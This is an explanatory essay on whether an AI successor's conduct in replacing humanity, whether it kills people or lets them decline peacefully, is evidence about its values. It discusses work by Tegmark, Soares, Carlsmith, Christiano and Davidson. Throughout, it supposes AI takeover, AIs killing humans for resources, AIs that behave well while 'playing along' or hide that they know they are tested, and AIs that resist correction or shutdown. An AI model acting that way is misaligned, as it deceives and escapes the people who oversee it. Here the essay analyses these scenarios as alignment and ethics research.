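# What the way an AI replaces humanity reveals about its values

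## Two ways AI could replace humanity, and how conduct can be evidence of values

An artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a society of them, may one day become humanity's successor, replacing it as the main power shaping the future. The successor might take power by killing people or forcing them aside, or it might live alongside a human population that shrinks over generations because few people have children. Does the way it replaces humanity reveal anything about its values, and so about the world it would build?

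On present evidence, the way an AI replaced humanity would reveal some of its values. An AI that killed people when it could easily have spared them would almost certainly lack a firm rule against killing, and it would probably care little about weaker beings in general. Its plans for the rest of the universe would be harder to infer. A peaceful decline would be some evidence of good values, but weaker evidence than a massacre would be of bad ones, because an AI with almost any plans could find it useful to wait.

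This is a claim about evidence, and its truth doesn't depend on whether killing is wrong in itself. It is also separate from the claim that violence changes the killer, so that an AI that fought its way to power would end up with worse values than it started with.

### Conquerors, Descendants and the cases between

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) described twelve ways the arrival of advanced AI might turn out. Two of them end with AIs and no humans.

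In "Conquerors", one or more AIs take control and kill everyone, quickly and by a method that people would probably not understand until too late. Tegmark suggests that the AI may see people as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. It may have nothing against people as such but dislike living next to thousands of hydrogen bombs on hair-trigger alert, or it may disapprove of how humans drive other species extinct. Or it may expect so many humans to resist a takeover that leaving them alive isn't worth the risk. Tegmark allows that the conquerors might then build a civilisation humans would have found sophisticated and worthy. They might also turn the cosmos into paper clips, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's deliberately silly example of a goal that a very intelligent machine could have.

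The replacement is gentler in "Descendants". Every human gets a robotic child who learns from them, adopts their values and makes them feel proud and loved. A worldwide one-child policy phases humans out, and the AIs treat the last of them so well that they feel like the luckiest generation in history. Tegmark adds that the policy may not be needed, because with poverty gone and entertainment good enough, birth rates could fall low enough to cause extinction. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a digest of the twelve futures for the Future of Life Institute, calls the scenario "a graceful exit".

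Tegmark then partly withdraws this contrast. He points out that, even over the billions of years that follow, the two futures may differ only in how the AIs treated the last few human generations. The charming robot children might be "playing along", and start making paper clips once the last person has died happy. If AIs with bad plans always did this, treating the last humans well would not be evidence of good values.

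In another of his examples, adapted from the roboticist Hans Moravec, a computer program arrives by radio from an alien civilisation, and the humans who run it find that it is a self-improving AI. It takes over, covers the planets with factories and builds antennas the size of solar systems. Humanity dies out, consoled by the thought that the machine must be doing something magnificent. But the antennas exist only to rebroadcast the same message, which is a sort of cosmic computer virus. The engineering misled the last humans, who would have guessed the machine's values better from how it treated them.

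Many possible replacements fall between the two scenarios. A takeover, in which AIs seize effectively all power against human wishes, need not kill everyone, or even very many people. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a set of rough estimates from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the average death toll at about half the people alive and the chance of extinction at about one in four. Redwood thinks the seizure of power itself could kill a majority or almost no one. Tegmark also describes an in-between case, "Zookeeper", in which an all-powerful AI keeps some humans as a curiosity, perhaps only enough to breed, and they lament their fate. Tegmark doesn't say what happens to everyone else.

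An AI could also sterilise people by force. Nobody would die early, and humans would be gone within a century or so, but this would still be coercion. The one-child policy in "Descendants" is closer to it than Tegmark's warm tone suggests, at least if the AIs would punish a couple for having a second child.

At the mild end, humanity might end by choice. Redwood does not count it as extinction if humans who could have continued make an informed decision to stop existing, or to change themselves into something very unlike humans. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a version in which AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they enjoyed sexbots more than real relationships. Alexander argues that a species bent on killing humanity would be less superior than it thinks,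 and says he would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not use force.

These intermediate cases matter because the AIs in "Conquerors" both seize power and kill, while those in "Descendants" do neither. Someone who compares only these extremes cannot tell how much of the difference in likely values comes from the seizure and how much from the killing. A takeover that spares everyone would let them consider the seizure separately.

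### Three things that "values" can mean

An AI's ultimate aims are what it would do with the resources it controls once nobody could stop it. Its kindness is the weight it gives to what existing weaker beings want, and one can measure this as the share of its resources it would spend on them. Its conduct norms are the rules it follows about how to treat others whatever its aims are, such as not killing, lying or stealing.

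People often talk about these as if they were the same, and in humans they often do go together, but they don't have to. A property developer may honour every contract and want only to cover the coast in car parks, while a revolutionary may want a just world and be willing to shoot people to get it. In AIs, the differences could be far greater. A successor could fill galaxies with joyful new minds and give nothing to the humans who were there first. Its aims might be very good, but it would show those humans no kindness in this sense. Another successor could devote a thousandth of everything it owns to the wishes of living humans, a level that Redwood treats as the threshold for a large motivation to keep people alive. Those humans would be richer than anyone in history, but if the rest went into paper clips, the future as a whole would still contain almost nothing of value.

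So the same act can be strong evidence about one kind of value and weak evidence about another. Killing all humans, for example, is close to decisive evidence that an AI lacks a conduct norm against killing, since an agent with a firm rule against it would kill only by mistake or under some exception such as self-defence. The killing also shows that the AI gave people's wishes, whatever weight it gave them, less weight than what it expected to gain by ignoring them. This is strong evidence against kindness if the gain was trivial, but weaker evidence if the AI was fighting for its survival.

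Ultimate aims are the hardest to infer, because an AI may kill as a means to another goal. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares lists several such instrumental reasons that would apply to an AI entirely indifferent to humans. It could burn the biosphere for energy, which would let it do everything else a little sooner. It could get far more energy by enclosing the sun, which would freeze Earth. And humans who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival.

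These reasons apply whatever the AI wants the energy or security for. An AI that wanted to build a paradise could use the sun's output just as well as one that wanted to make paper clips, and could worry just as much about rivals. But Soares adds that an AI that cared enough about having humans around would not kill them. So on his account, the AI's kindness is what restrains it, and good plans for distant galaxies would not be enough.

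Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied beneath Soares's post that the resources at stake are such a small share of the total that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh them. He thought humans were more likely to die because powerful AIs were at war with one another and could not risk falling behind, or because weak AIs could find no safer way to win. On either account, an AI that killed everyone under no pressure would have shown a lack of kindness, but Christiano worried that there may well be pressure.

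Restraint can also be instrumental. Redwood notes that an AI might do better by killing fewer people, for example because it needs human allies during a transitional period. Similarly, the robot children who are only playing along are gentle because it helps them do whatever they are waiting to do.

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, from the research organisation Forethought, applies a similar distinction to seizing power. It argues that whether an agent takes over depends mostly on its drive to cooperate and to respect property, law and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on its long-term goals. Any agent that judges actions purely by their results could use more power to achieve more of the results it wants, good or bad. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that the AI was uncooperative, but only moderate evidence that its other values were worse than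 expected. This seems right about taking power, but an AI that killed people after it had won and had nothing left to fear from them would reveal more about its values.

### What would make a successor's future worse

Drawing a conclusion about the future from an AI's conduct requires a standard for judging one future worse than another. Two are in common use. One is considered human values, meaning the values people would hold after long thought and with good information. The other is impartial welfare, which adds up how well life goes for every being that can fare well or badly, and counts digital minds on the same terms as human ones.

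The standards agree about the paper clip scenario. In the more pessimistic of Astral Codex Ten's two stories, the machine that fills the galaxy is not conscious, makes no art and has no interest in philosophy. Nothing in that galaxy goes well or badly for anyone. Tegmark similarly would call a cosmos settled by unconscious AIs a waste of space, however fancy its architecture.

The two standards give different verdicts on successors that are happy but strange. A galaxy full of contented minds, each a near copy of the next, without friendship or curiosity, would rate very highly on a welfare count, but a great many people would, on reflection, think it a terrible loss. Alexander, for example, would more willingly accept successors that were clearly distinct individuals, and he worries about losing art, philosophy and curiosity for its own sake. The choice of standard also affects how much we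 can learn from an AI killing humans. Its disregard for humans is fairly direct evidence about whether it shares human values, but less direct evidence about whether it would create, or be, something whose life goes well.

Judging what the manner of replacement reveals about an AI's values requires comparing the future under a successor that kills humans with the future under one that doesn't. Redwood Research expects the long-run future to be much less good after a takeover by misaligned AIs (AIs that flagrantly defy their developers' intentions), even if humans survive. That may be true, but it compares a future run by AIs with one run by humans. The comparison between successors also has to exclude the deaths themselves. They are an enormous harm, but counting them would make the killer's future worse even if its values were no worse than the other successor's.

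### How an act shifts the odds

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how an observation should change a belief. It has a convenient form in terms of odds. Suppose there are only two possibilities, that an AI has bad ultimate aims or that it has good ones, and suppose it then kills. Writing P for probability and reading the upright bar as "given", the rule is:

P(bad | kills) ÷ P(good | kills) = [P(bad) ÷ P(good)] × [P(kills | bad) ÷ P(kills | good)]

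The left side is the odds after the killing. The first bracket on the right is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the killing. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the killing is if the aims are bad than if they are good. A ratio of 1 means the killing is no evidence either way.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 AIs have bad aims and 100 have good aims, and that an AI kills with probability 0.6 if its aims are bad and 0.1 if they are good. On average, 60 of the bad AIs and 10 of the good ones kill, so 60 of the 70 killers have bad aims. Seeing an AI kill should therefore raise the probability that it has bad aims from 50% to about 86%. Of the 130 AIs that stay peaceful, 40 have bad aims, so seeing an AI stay peaceful should lower the probability only to about 31%.

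The lopsidedness comes from the numbers chosen for the example, in which AIs with good aims rarely kill, while both sorts of AI are fairly often peaceful. There is still reason to expect something similar outside the example, because a bad AI that has some reason to wait looks like a good one while it waits.

The prior odds should reflect what one believed just before learning whether the AI would kill, and even odds are only a convenient assumption. If the AI had already seized power by force, that fact should have shifted the odds before anyone died, and counting it again along with the killing would overstate the evidence.

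The rest of the calculation depends on the two conditional probabilities, which change easily with the assumptions. Suppose that AIs often come to power in the middle of a war in which even those with good aims would kill with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1.2, and killing raises the probability of bad aims to just 55%. Suppose instead that good AIs still kill with probability 0.1, but that bad ones usually find it easier to wait, and so kill with probability only 0.2. Then a killing would still raise the probability of bad aims to 67%, but a peaceful decline would lower it only slightly, to 47%. No one has observed an AI replacing a species, so estimates of these two probabilities have to be based on argument and on how people and present-day AI models behave when they have the chance to harm someone.

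## The case that killing or sparing humans reveals an AI's values

Some prominent people in technology doubt that the manner of replacement matters much. Larry Page, the cofounder of Google, once told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and that the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by reward), has asked people to consider whether it would be so bad if AIs refused to cooperate, took over and killed everyone. Soares and another AI safety researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, think it would be very bad. They quote both remarks in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone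 Dies*.

Scott Alexander's essay for Astral Codex Ten, which opens with the quarrel between Page and Musk, comes close to concluding that winning by killing humans is a bad sign about an AI successor. The opposite would follow if the best always won, because winning would then be a good sign about the winner, however it won.

### The alien fleet

Alexander supposes that the AIs replacing humanity are provably conscious, exist as separate individuals and care about art and philosophy. Something about being replaced still bothers him, and he explains it with a story. Scientists detect a massive alien fleet heading for Earth, translate some of its messages and learn that the aliens plan to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens have far better technology, but a microbe or a computer virus might stop them, as happens in science fiction. Alexander asks whether people should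 use it.

Alexander bets that even Page would side with the humans here, although the aliens are more advanced and presumably have hopes and dreams. He doesn't think this is prejudice, any more than it would be racist for a Native American to object to English colonists wiping out Native Americans. He says the basic rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which side is more advanced. He adds that aliens who want to kill humanity are "not as superior to us as they think".

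Most of this is a moral argument about when people may resist. The remark about superiority could mean that respect for other people's lives is part of what makes a civilisation superior, in which case the plan to kill lowers the aliens' standing whatever else is true of them. Or it could mean that the plan is a clue to things humans can't yet see, such as what the aliens would do with the rest of the galaxy. Alexander doesn't say which he has in mind. Only the second reading yields a prediction about the future, and it takes several steps to get there:

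1. People do not want to die, and a successor would know this. (Empirical, and hardly in dispute.)
2. A successor strong enough to replace humanity could usually do so without killing people, at a modest cost to itself. (Empirical, and very much in dispute.)
3. An agent that gave real weight to people's wishes, or kept a firm rule against killing, would not kill them when it could avoid it at a modest cost. (Conceptual: this is roughly what it means to have kindness or such a rule.)
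4. So a successor that killed people probably had neither the kindness nor the rule. (From 1 to 3.)
5. Successors that have neither are more likely to have bad ultimate aims than successors that have at least one of them. (Empirical, once someone has chosen a standard for what counts as bad.)
6. So a killing makes a bad future more probable. (From 4 and 5, provided that the AIs that kill are fairly typical of the unkind ones.)

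Premise 5 is the hardest to defend. The alien fleet story makes it feel natural but gives no argument for it, and some details count slightly against it. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, so a galaxy full of them might have quite high total welfare. The English colonists also went on to build a society with art, science and happiness. Someone could agree with everything Alexander writes about resisting the fleet and still expect the aliens to do something worthwhile with the galaxy.

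### Niceness, and what is left when power is gone

The most direct argument that an AI's conduct reveals its values is based on kindness. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest account of it in his essay *Being nicer than Clippy* ("Clippy" is a nickname for the AI that makes paperclips). Carlsmith borrows a thought experiment that Yudkowsky put to the podcaster Lex Fridman. Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being trapped inside a computer that belongs to extremely slow-moving aliens. Their society includes something like factory farming, and Fridman wants their world to be very different. Yudkowsky asked whether he would slaughter them all on his way out. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman was nice and would not, and Fridman eventually agreed.

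The puzzle puts a human in roughly the position of a fast, powerful AI among slow, weak people. Carlsmith thinks Fridman holds back because nice agents respond directly to the preferences of those they deal with. The aliens don't want to die, and to a nice agent this is in itself a reason not to kill them, though other reasons might outweigh it. Carlsmith points out that a view about the best use of matter can't explain Fridman's restraint, because probably no one thinks living aliens are the best use of the aliens' atoms.

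Niceness in this sense also involves treating others with dignity and helping them on their own terms when this takes little effort or few resources, but it does not require adopting their goals. Carlsmith rejects the theory that acting rightly simply means satisfying everyone's preferences, partly because some of those preferences could belong to sadists. He suggests that people test themselves by asking whether aliens who discovered that they were about to create humanity would have reason to fear it as Yudkowsky fears the paperclip maker.

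Carlsmith connects niceness with boundaries. Human ethics and law divide the world into spheres that belong to different people, such as a body, a home or a country, and set rules for crossing between them. This lets people who want different things live together in peace. Carlsmith calls a wish to control what others do in their own sphere a "meddling preference". Boundaries have exceptions, so nobody may torture a child even at home. But he observes that people usually justify crossing a boundary by pointing to another violation, such as child abuse or genocide. An AI that killed people for their atoms would have no such justification.

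In Yudkowsky's picture of the world, as Carlsmith describes it, only hard power and ethics make boundaries hold. This explains why an AI's conduct is most revealing after it has won. Human power no longer protects anyone then, and if the AI also has no further use for people, only what it cares about can protect them. An AI that killed everyone at that point would have shown that it lacked anything like what stopped Fridman.

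A lack of niceness could also make the future worse directly. The successor would probably deal with other weak beings after humans. It might reach planets where other civilisations were just beginning, or create digital minds to work for it. If it killed humans because it didn't care what weak beings wanted, these others could expect no better treatment. But it might instead have killed humans because they were dangerous, or because of something peculiar to its dealings with them. In that case, its treatment of humans would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat other weak beings.

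People also disagree about whether niceness towards existing beings would survive long reflection, even in humans. This came up in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, in an argument mainly about whether an AI would have even a tiny amount of kindness. Paul Christiano argued there that people who are kind to cows want the actual cows in the field to get what the cows want, and don't just enjoy the idea of cows.

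Another commenter expected that, after enough thought, they would give no special consideration to minds alive in 2022 over possible minds that seemed better. Christiano replied that he didn't believe humans would eliminate 99% of their kindness to existing beings if they had time to reflect, and that ordinary people would doubt it too. If the commenter is right, an AI could share humanity's considered values and still lack that kindness, so a massacre would be weaker evidence against the rest of its values. Christiano's guess about human nature seems more plausible, but nobody has observed people reflecting for long enough to test it.

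Carlsmith's account supports premise 4 much better than premise 5. He separates the worry that AIs will kill everyone from the worry that they will steer the future towards nothing of value. To show that one could happen without the other, he imagines kindly, law-abiding people who would fill the galaxies with paperclips. He also points out that a utilitarian with enough power might, in theory, kill everyone to make room for something happier. He concedes that niceness alone does not guarantee even a minimally good future, because some agents who care about love, joy and beauty must have enough power to keep those things in the world.

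### One failure behind both outcomes

A killing could also be evidence about an AI's aims without affecting those aims, just as a measles rash is evidence of a fever because the same infection causes both. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the common cause is a failure to give a superintelligence good values, which they expect from anyone who builds one on the current trajectory. That failure would lead the AI to kill everyone and would also leave the galaxies "empty and lifeless".

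Yudkowsky and Soares describe their own values as cosmopolitan, meaning that they care about minds in general, including minds with strange bodies and goals quite unlike human ones. But most possible minds are not cosmopolitan in return. If a superintelligence without cosmopolitan values got to the universe's resources first, it would probably use them in a way that left no room for any other civilisation in its region. Yudkowsky and Soares call this something like a cosmic paradox of tolerance, in which people who want a diverse future can't hand control of it to a mind that would make everything the same. They also think that someone who cared deeply about the long-term future would not kill everyone who got in the way of their vision, as a supervillain would.

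Soares illustrates the point with a parable about an engineer who is comforted by the thought that an AI's values will at least be complex. The AI then burns everyone for fuel and spreads to other stars, where it does the same to the young alien civilisations it finds. It uses the energy to build galaxies of puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures dance and speak and no two utterances are alike. The shows are very complex, but nobody is there to watch them, because the AI has no feelings and took itself apart long ago. Both the killing and the waste happen because the AI optimises without concern for other minds.

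Alexander ends his essay with a hopeful version of the same thought. He argues that making a successor species people could be proud of takes the same work as making one they could trust to decide humanity's fate. If so, developers who did that work would get both a good future and gentle treatment, while developers who skipped it might get neither.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this kind of evidence could be. Suppose developers have an even chance of giving an AI good values. If they succeed, the AI kills humanity with probability 0.02 and leaves a worthless future with probability 0.05. If they fail, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose also that the killing is connected with the future's value only through whether the developers succeeded. Before the AI acts, the probability of a worthless future is 47.5%. It rises to about 87% if the AI kills humanity and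 falls to about 30% if it doesn't. This shift is large even if killing doesn't change the AI's aims.

But someone who already knew that the developers had failed, perhaps because the AI had seized power against their wishes, would put the probability of a worthless future at 90%, and learning of a killing wouldn't change it. A massacre would then be further evidence only if failure comes in degrees and the AIs that kill tend to be the worse failures, which may well be true but is an extra assumption. For Yudkowsky and Soares, a massacre would be especially uninformative, since they expect one from nearly any superintelligence that people could build today. An AI that spared humans despite having nothing to gain from them would surprise them more, and so be more informative.

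The argument also depends on its figure of 0.9 for the chance that an AI with the wrong values would waste the universe. In response to *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano complained that Soares had not engaged with the best version of the view held by people like Sutton and the economist Robin Hanson. On their behalf, he argued that the paperclip example works only because it assumes, quite unrealistically, that whatever AIs bring about will be sterile and uninteresting. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* similarly traces much of the belief that futures shaped by unaligned AIs are nearly worthless to the stereotype of the paperclip maximiser, and cites a Twitter poll by its author as evidence of the stereotype's influence.

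In a 2018 blog post, Christiano considered unaligned AIs, meaning AIs that are not trying to do what humans want. He guessed that letting them flourish on their own terms would recover about a quarter of the value lost by not building aligned ones, but added that further thought might move the figure to 0% or above 90%. In the invented example, if the chance that a failed AI leaves a worthless future is 0.4 instead of 0.9, a killing raises the probability of such a future from 22.5% to only 39%. A common cause can therefore make killing strong evidence of bad aims only for someone who already thinks that AIs with the wrong values are very likely to leave a worthless future.

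### The golden rule and a test for successors

Christiano's post was mainly about which unaligned AIs would make good successors, a different question that he considered perhaps the most important in moral philosophy. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. He started from the golden rule, which he finds compelling even when nobody can return the favour. He says he wants to help people in abject poverty, and animals in factory farms, largely because he would have wanted their help if the positions were reversed. He feels similarly about aliens.

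On this approach, a strong agent that spares the weak follows a rule it would want others to follow if it were weak. Christiano turned the idea into a thought experiment, which he explained again in the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*.

Imagine that people have enormous computers and are afraid of building an AI that goes wrong. Instead, they simulate a planet like Earth and let evolution run, restarting as often as necessary, until it produces an intelligent species with a civilisation slightly less mature than humanity's. They could then show its members the real world and hand over control of it. Since the newcomers run on computers, they think very fast and can become very numerous, so they can do whatever people had hoped an AI would do.

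To explain why anyone would agree to this, Christiano asks readers to suppose that every civilisation did the same. Each would give up its own world but might get another if a different civilisation simulated it and let it out. In the interview he compares this to musical chairs. The same sorts of values would end up in charge of the same number of worlds, only in different places, and nobody would have had to take a 10% risk of extinction.

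The obvious problem is that some civilisations would not reciprocate. Suppose six of ten civilisations are willing to hand over control and four are not, and that simulated civilisations have the same mixture. If each willing civilisation releases a simulated one at random, then on average 3.6 of their six worlds go to other willing civilisations and 2.4 go to unwilling ones. The unwilling also keep their original four worlds, so the number held by willing civilisations falls from six to 3.6.

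So Christiano adds a test. The makers of a simulated civilisation release it only if it would itself hand control to a civilisation that passed the same test. All six worlds then stay with willing civilisations, and the unwilling ones are left with the risk from whatever AI they build. If only one civilisation in ten passes, the search takes ten times the resources, but Christiano doesn't think the calculation changes much otherwise.

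Christiano suggests that the makers could predict what a society like the modern world would do by simulating smaller groups making the important decisions, without ever simulating more than 100,000 people. The simulated world would have to look real, with a plausible fossil record and sky, because the makers want to know how the simulated people behave when they believe they evolved naturally.

The last step of the argument appeals to self-interest. People considering such a scheme might themselves be a simulated civilisation whose makers are watching to see whether they would go through with it. If so, going through with it is how they get out. Christiano concludes that even a selfish agent might find the bargain attractive, at least compared with a 10% risk of extinction.

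Christiano does not recommend this scheme. In the interview he calls the simulation argument "super weird" and says it probably doesn't matter in practice. The scheme would need a copy of the process that produced humans, which nobody can make. He proposes it to show that at least one sort of unaligned successor would be acceptable, so that people start asking which others might be. Even then it would be a plan B. He would still much rather build an aligned AI, because that leaves people free to change their minds later.

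### Passing the test for the wrong reasons

One of several difficulties that readers of the 2018 post raised was that the test refers to itself. A civilisation that would hand its world to just anyone is no better a choice than a random one, so the makers need a civilisation that would check whether its own successor would check, and so on. The reader who raised this thought that making such nested judgements properly would take a better formal theory of decisions than anyone has. Christiano thought it required nothing so complicated. The makers could estimate the probability that a civilisation would run the same scheme, and release it with that probability. They couldn't define the scheme formally, but they could watch people building an AI and see whether those people were following it.

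The same reader doubted that anyone could predict what an alien society would do, and suggested that this might be about as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano pointed out that the simulated aliens would be no smarter than their makers, who could run the simulation and watch rather than rely on theory alone. The makers could also rerun it under many conditions, and might even recruit some of the aliens to explain how their society makes decisions.

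A related problem was that a perfect simulation has to be smaller than the computer it runs on, and any simulation inside it must be smaller still. Control could therefore pass only to ever smaller civilisations unless the makers predicted some of the results without computing them. Christiano proposed faking those results. To find out what people would do after seeing the output of a vast computation, the makers could show them a made-up output.

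These replies are reasonable for a thought experiment. They help much less with a real AI, because it may be at least as fast and intelligent as the people judging it, and nobody can rerun its whole history to see how its society makes decisions.

Deception is a harder objection to answer. Christiano acknowledged in the post that the argument depends on how accurately the makers can judge intentions and on whether a civilisation can look nice and then defect. When he asked his critic which part seemed most difficult, he listed the possibility that the aliens would realise they were in a simulation and hide it, among others. His replies give no specific method for detecting this.

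In the interview he worries about a more ordinary version of the problem. Companies can train AIs to be extremely persuasive and likeable, so people may be surrounded by systems that "want random garbage" and plead very movingly for their rights. 80,000 Hours reports that he is unsure how bad it would be to give such systems what they asked for, but is not happy about it. Charm is poor evidence of values because an AI can produce it so easily. Sparing people after a takeover should be better evidence, provided that the AI has to give something up to do so and doesn't think anyone is still testing it.

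That second condition is a problem for the argument from reciprocity, even without deception. If a selfish civilisation has good reason to hand over its world, doing so does not show that it is kind. One reader asked Christiano whether the golden rule is about what a person values or is a policy that a clever agent would follow whatever it valued. Someone who treated it as both might count the same intuition twice and end up too nice. Christiano replied that the intuition is older than the distinction, but he accepted that if decision theory turned out to explain the intuition, the intuition would be weaker evidence about values.

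The same applies to an AI that spares humans. It might care about them, or it might suspect that stronger beings are watching and will treat it the way it treats weaker ones. The second motive would still be valuable in a successor, since it would protect humans, and probably aliens too, as long as the AI thought something stronger might exist. But it would only show that the AI follows a norm about how to treat others, which leaves open what the AI planned to do with unowned galaxies.

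The test in Christiano's scheme selects civilisations that cooperate. People have reason to hope that such a civilisation would also do something good with the universe because it evolved as humans did, on a planet like Earth. Christiano guesses that small changes to the process, such as making the planets 10% smaller, would not matter much morally. But a present-day AI comes from a very different process, so passing the test would show only that it cooperates. One commenter argued that people would accept the simulated civilisation only because they already expected it to have roughly decent values, which suggests that much of their confidence comes from the shared origin.

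Another reader distinguished two ways a successor could be good. It could be good directly, because people would approve of what it does with the universe, or indirectly, because giving it control somehow helps beings with human-like values get control elsewhere. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about the indirect kind, though he found the distinction muddled. If he is right, a reciprocating AI could deserve control of the universe whatever it meant to do with its own share. Its treatment of humans would then be important evidence of its fitness to succeed them, but wouldn't show that its aims were good.

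Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives a more recent answer to Christiano's question in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on philosophy and change their values as a result, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. This standard concerns how an AI arrives at its aims, so an AI would not meet it merely by leaving humans alone.

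## The case that an AI's conduct and its aims can come apart

An AI could want good things for the universe while breaking every rule about how to treat people, or want nothing worth having while keeping them all. If many AIs would be like this, premise 5 in the argument from the alien fleet is doubtful, because an AI's lack of kindness, or of a rule against killing, would be weak evidence about its ultimate aims.

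Tom Davidson makes the fullest case for separating an AI's conduct from its aims in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, written for Forethought in 2025. He asks whether an AI that seized power would use the universe worse than a human who did. As part of his answer, he works out how much a takeover should change our opinion of the AI's values.

### Two curves and a threshold

Davidson expects the average future AI to have better values, by human standards, than the average human. Humans fall well short of those standards, he thinks, because evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from selfish behaviour during their own lives. Developers can watch an AI throughout its training and put a great deal of effort into rewarding it for being honest and kind. But he is much less sure about AIs' values than about humans', because people know that most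 other people like friendship, games, love and pleasure, whereas a future AI might care about something that everyone finds bizarre.

He draws this as two bell curves. The AI curve has a better average than the human curve but is much wider. He then draws a line to mark how bad an agent's values would have to be for it to seize power, and looks only at the agents past that line. Because the AI curve has a longer tail, the AIs that seize power can be worse on average than the humans who do, even if AIs in general are better.

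To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AIs. If every agent scoring below −2 seizes power, about 2% of humans and 16% of AIs do so. The humans who seize power average about −2.4, and the AIs who do average about −3.6.

On this view, a takeover would be a reason to think much worse of an AI's aims. The expected score drops from 1 to −3.6, and the values that led the AI to seize power also determine what it does with the galaxies.

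### Why Davidson drops the threshold

Davidson says the line he has drawn is "not quite the right way to think about it". He thinks whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on whether it is cooperative, because power is useful for both good and bad goals. For an AI, being cooperative includes being willing to let humans correct it or switch it off, which safety researchers call corrigibility.

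Developers therefore have to make the AI corrigible and also give it good aims. A takeover shows that they failed at corrigibility. Davidson thinks they probably did worse than hoped at the aims as well, but some obstacles may affect only corrigibility. He mentions the idea, associated with Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that corrigibility is unnatural. Roughly, a capable agent will tend to resist correction because correction interferes with its goals, whether those goals are good or bad. He therefore considers a takeover "only a moderate update" towards worse values.

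A second invented example makes "moderate" more concrete. Out of 100 AIs, 80 are cooperative, and 60 of those have good aims. Of the 20 uncooperative ones, 10 do. If every uncooperative AI takes over when it can and no cooperative one does, a takeover lowers the probability that the AI is cooperative from 80% to zero, but the probability that its aims are good only from 70% to 50%.

One in three of the AIs with bad aims takes over, compared with one in seven of those with good aims, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.3. The ratio is above 1 only because uncooperative AIs tend to have bad aims. If cooperativeness and aims were independent, the ratio would be 1, and a takeover would be no evidence about aims.

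The same calculation works for killing if "cooperative" is replaced with "kind, or bound by a rule against killing". The parallel is imperfect because power is useful for almost any aim, while an agent whose idea of a good result includes the people now alive has no use for their deaths. Killing therefore rules out some good aims that a bloodless takeover does not.

Davidson is also optimistic because he doesn't expect AIs to want anything very alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that humans and AIs both pick up, and that developers will largely succeed in getting AIs to pursue good ones. He grants that values can change beyond recognition as knowledge grows. People a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good. But human values could shift just as far if humans stayed in charge.

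Davidson is more worried about training in automated environments, where a program scores an AI on whether it finished a task. This could give AIs drives such as making progress minute by minute, using resources well and disliking signs that they are behind schedule. None of these drives is cruel, and a colleague who had them would be pleasant to work with, but they offer almost no guidance on what to do with a galaxy. Davidson still expects such AIs to create a lot of value, because they would have had some training in kindness too, but he thinks they might waste large parts of the future.

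### If alignment is hard, both can fail together

When Davidson's piece appeared on the forum LessWrong, the commenter evhub objected that it was right only if alignment is easy. Evhub thought alignment would probably be hard if training rewarded an AI mainly for outcomes. Davidson asked whether hard alignment would make a takeover worse or only more likely. The reply was that it would do both, because the difficulty of alignment affects whether an AI has values that lead it to take over and how bad those values are.

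The objection holds even if corrigibility and good aims are unrelated at any given level of alignment difficulty. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, 5% of AIs take over and 90% have good aims. If it is hard, 60% take over and 30% have good aims. Before a takeover, the probability of good aims is 60%. A takeover makes it about 92% likely that alignment is hard, and the probability of good aims falls to about 35%. The takeover is evidence that alignment is hard, which makes it less likely that the developers succeeded at any part of it, including giving the AI good aims.

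This is the best objection to the word "moderate", but it is weaker when applied to killing. By the time an AI has seized power, people already know that alignment was probably hard, so a massacre afterwards gives them new evidence only about that particular AI.

Other readers gave reasons for the opposite view. One thought that training data shape an AI's values more than the training method does, so developers could still control the values by controlling the data. Another pointed out that the decision whether to work on alignment depends most on cases where developers only just fail, and that an AI that went only slightly wrong is more likely to keep some human values.

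People also disagreed about whether an AI's wrong aims would be alien, in the sense that people couldn't describe them. A critic cited neural networks that learned goals their trainers never intended, such as one that was supposed to identify tumours but identified rulers instead. Someone replied that these cases show an AI's goals may differ from the ones people give it, not that people would be unable to describe them. The critic accepted this distinction and still expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to put into human terms, but knew of no strong evidence for this.

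### Humans who seize power

Davidson applies the same reasoning to people. Humans vary enormously in how moral they are, and he suspects that anyone who seized power for a small group would be self-obsessed and high in the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Such a person might also be sadistic or vengeful, which an AI with strange aims would have no reason to be. But people often behave badly to get something, and a ruler with total security and limitless wealth might have less reason to do so. Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

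If he is right, conduct is better evidence of aims in people than in AIs. Ruthlessness and cruelty are often part of the same human personality, whereas an AI's ruthlessness might come from a single training failure that didn't affect its other values.

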